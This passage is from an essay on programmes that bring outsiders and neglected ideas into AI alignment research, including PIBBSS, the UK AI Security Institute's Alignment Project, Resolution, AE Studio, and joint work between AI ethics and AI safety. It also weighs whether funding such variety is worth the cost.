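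By 2024, PIBBSS reported more senior fellows, more work that was ready to publish and more research on current AI systems. Of the eight mentors who rated the results, six gave at least 7 out of 10. One mentor described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability), praise that judges the paper by the standards of one of the field's most popular subjects. The organisers wanted a better balance of research directions in later rounds. As fellows learn to do work that researchers in the field recognise as good, they may also become more like those researchers.

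The clearest success is an idea from physics. Manifund's *PIBBSS affiliate program funding 6 months 6 affiliates or more*, a request for funding, lists among PIBBSS's results a 2024 paper by Adam Shai and colleagues. They used computational mechanics, a theory of what a system has to store about the past to predict the future. The theory implies that an ideal predictor keeps track of the probability of each possible hidden state of the world. Shai and colleagues found these probabilities laid out in the predicted geometric pattern inside a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

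Shai spent more than a decade in neuroscience before turning to AI. He has since co-founded the research organisation Simplex and now mentors newcomers at MATS. An approach from outside can therefore become an established agenda within a couple of years. New researchers will then learn both the approach and its assumptions from a mentor.

Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants for the fellowship totalling $1,686,290. The organisation that runs it has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence but kept the fellowship's name. In 2026, PIBBSS reported more than 73 alumni, including some at Anthropic, Google, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. That year it also invited about 20 researchers to Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. The invitation mentions linguistics, media studies and the humanities, which earlier rounds had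 barely reached.

These figures describe careers and do not measure how new anyone's ideas were. One critic urged PIBBSS to publish how it selects applicants and sets research priorities. Its programme director, clem acs, agreed that this was important and that PIBBSS did not do it very well. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the fellowship favours unusual ideas or ideas that alignment mentors already like.

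### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for researchers in many disciplines. Geoffrey Irving was then the institute's chief scientist.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides alignment into questions for particular disciplines and suggests that readers go straight to their own, so outsiders can apply without first learning the whole field. An economist, for example, can start on a problem without reading *Superintelligence*. But the institute's staff have already decided what the problem is, so this approach brings in new methods more easily than new framings, though the institute also invited proposals on questions it had not listed.

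The fund began with just over £15 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the successful projects came from eight countries.

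Some of the grants went to people with long careers in other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying which rules and incentives should apply to AI systems, and whether making a system forget things could improve its behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing an AI training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. This could help developers predict what kind of system the training will produce.

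The institute assessed innovation, along with relevance, feasibility, actionability and team quality, but has not published scores for any of them. One early result, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), examines a method used between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and its later fine-tuning. OpenAI had published its own study of this method in March 2026, so the paper tests an approach that a leading company was already exploring. Such tests are useful, but this one is not an example of a new direction, though one paper cannot represent 60 projects.

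OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that today's dominant methods may not keep working as AI becomes more capable, which would make it especially important to have others doing "uncorrelated work". This is the critics' argument about shared errors, made here by one of the largest employers of alignment researchers. OpenAI says its money did not influence which projects the fund chose.

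The British government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. UK AISI later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, but that it expected to offer other academic grants.

By then Irving and others from the institute's alignment team had left to start Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of pure mathematics to how AI systems learn. Resolution believes that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets". It plans to pursue several theoretical approaches at once, each led by a director with considerable freedom over research and hiring.

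Resolution has far more money than the programmes for outsiders. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, with another $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's fund. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant the funder's largest ever for AI safety, and says the funder wants to fund teams generously when it believes in them.

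Relying on one large organisation to keep ideas varied may be risky, since all the directors report to Irving and nearly all the money comes from one funder. Resolution brings the groups together for speed, reasoning that groups in the same building can quickly notice when one approach fills a gap in another, whereas separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months would get few chances to do so before superintelligence arrives. But as in Zollman's simulations, rapid sharing can make everyone drop a good option too soon.

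Resolution recognises the tendency towards uniformity and plans to give some of its money to outside researchers. It also warns that it does not plan to hire people who need much mentoring, and that it may compete with other organisations for the experienced researchers who could mentor them.

### Neglected approaches and separate groups

AE Studio, which surveyed alignment researchers in 2024, looks for neglected ideas rather than unusual people. It argues that the field's talent and money are concentrated on "a handful of consensus agendas", and that trying many long shots gives a good chance of finding something that works. If 50 unrelated ideas each had a 2% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would work, but this would fall to 10% if each had only a 0.2% chance.

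AE Studio lists papers and collaborators, including researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and Princeton, but does not say how many approaches it has tried or abandoned. Its ideas may also be less independent of each other than they look. The company thinks alignment will survive further training only if it also makes a model more capable. If the company chooses projects on that basis and the assumption is wrong, many of them could fail together.

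Another possibility is to support groups that already have their own assumptions. Some people in the field describe Epoch as a separate culture, and it became one without a fellowship for outsiders. A lasting organisation can give its members years to develop an unusual view, while a fellow who returns to an ordinary job after three months may soon have to work on somebody else's agenda. Nobody has measured whether such groups produce more new ideas than other organisations of the same size.

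### Joining AI safety and AI ethics

AI ethics researchers already have different training, employers and reading from people in AI safety, so working with them could add variety without anyone having to recruit newcomers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways of handling the tension between the two communities:

- In radical confrontation, people mainly try to discredit the other side. Careful criticism can reveal hidden assumptions, but confrontation often turns into personal attacks.
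- In disengagement, people avoid the disagreement, for example by saying that they only do technical work.
- In compartmentalised coexistence, the two sides attend the same events but divide up the subject, with one taking fairness and the other alignment. They may then reinvent each other's ideas.
- In critical bridging, they state where they disagree and look for problems they can work on together.

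Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging between AI ethics and AI safety. They would start with problems the two communities share instead of trying to merge them or reconcile their moral outlooks. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and found that both sets dealt with AI decisions that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. When they examine a benchmark, ethics researchers tend to ask whether it captures fairness, while safety researchers tend to ask whether it reveals unreliable or uncontrollable behaviour. A team with both kinds of researcher might notice flaws that either would miss alone.

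The papers have also become more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. The communities' ideas may be converging, or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more uniform. Their comparison leaves out blog posts.

Roytburg and Miller found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together, and they propose shared research programmes and conferences. For example, they suggest combining work on holding institutions accountable for AI with work on supervising very capable systems. They say cooperation is difficult because ethics researchers worry that attention to distant catastrophes takes resources from people AI is harming now, while engineers complain that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a system.

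A common curriculum could remove the variety that made cooperation attractive. Suppose errors correlate at 0.3 within each of two large communities and at 0.05 between them. Either community alone is equivalent to at most about 3.3 independent people, and the two together to about 5.7. If shared reading raised the correlation between them to 0.2, the two together would be equivalent to only 4. Working on the same problem with different methods would preserve more of the benefit. So far the case for joint work rests on the overlap between the two literatures, not on evidence that mixed teams have more original ideas.

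### Is variety worth paying for?

A programme that funds people because they are different may spend scarce money and mentors' time on weak ideas. PIBBSS itself is sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it" and wants a specific reason to think another field will help. If Wentworth is right that newcomers mostly start with the same few ideas, some searches for outsiders will also find little variety. Mentors are probably scarcer than money now. Resolution reports that a shortage of experienced researchers is one reason funders don't spend more, and a mentor who spends the summer on a hopeless project gives up other research.

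One more person adds little to an approach on which hundreds already work. Suppose the popular approach has a 50% chance of success, and moving five researchers elsewhere lowers this to 49%. If the five pursue an unrelated idea with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one approach works rises to about 52%. If their idea has only a 1% chance, the combined chance falls slightly below 50%. The break-even point is about 2%. An idea that will probably fail can therefore still be worth funding, unless it has almost no chance of success or would fail for the same reasons as the popular approach.

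Mentoring outsiders may also be a better use of researchers' time than it seems. Eight of the ten mentors who answered PIBBSS's 2022 survey said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. These mentors had volunteered, so they were probably more open to outsiders than most researchers. In 2023, a few fellows worked without a mentor, and the organisers thought this went well.

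Funders could make better decisions if programmes measured novelty. Of the programmes described here, only Refine published a score against a target for new agendas, and Shimi both set the target and judged the result. In a fairer test, judges from several schools of thought would rate project summaries without knowing which programme each came from. The Alignment Project could also follow the 41 applicants it shortlisted but did not fund, and compare their later work with that of the 60 it funded. Because a new method can be useless, the judges would also need to check whether other researchers had adopted it and what they had found with it.
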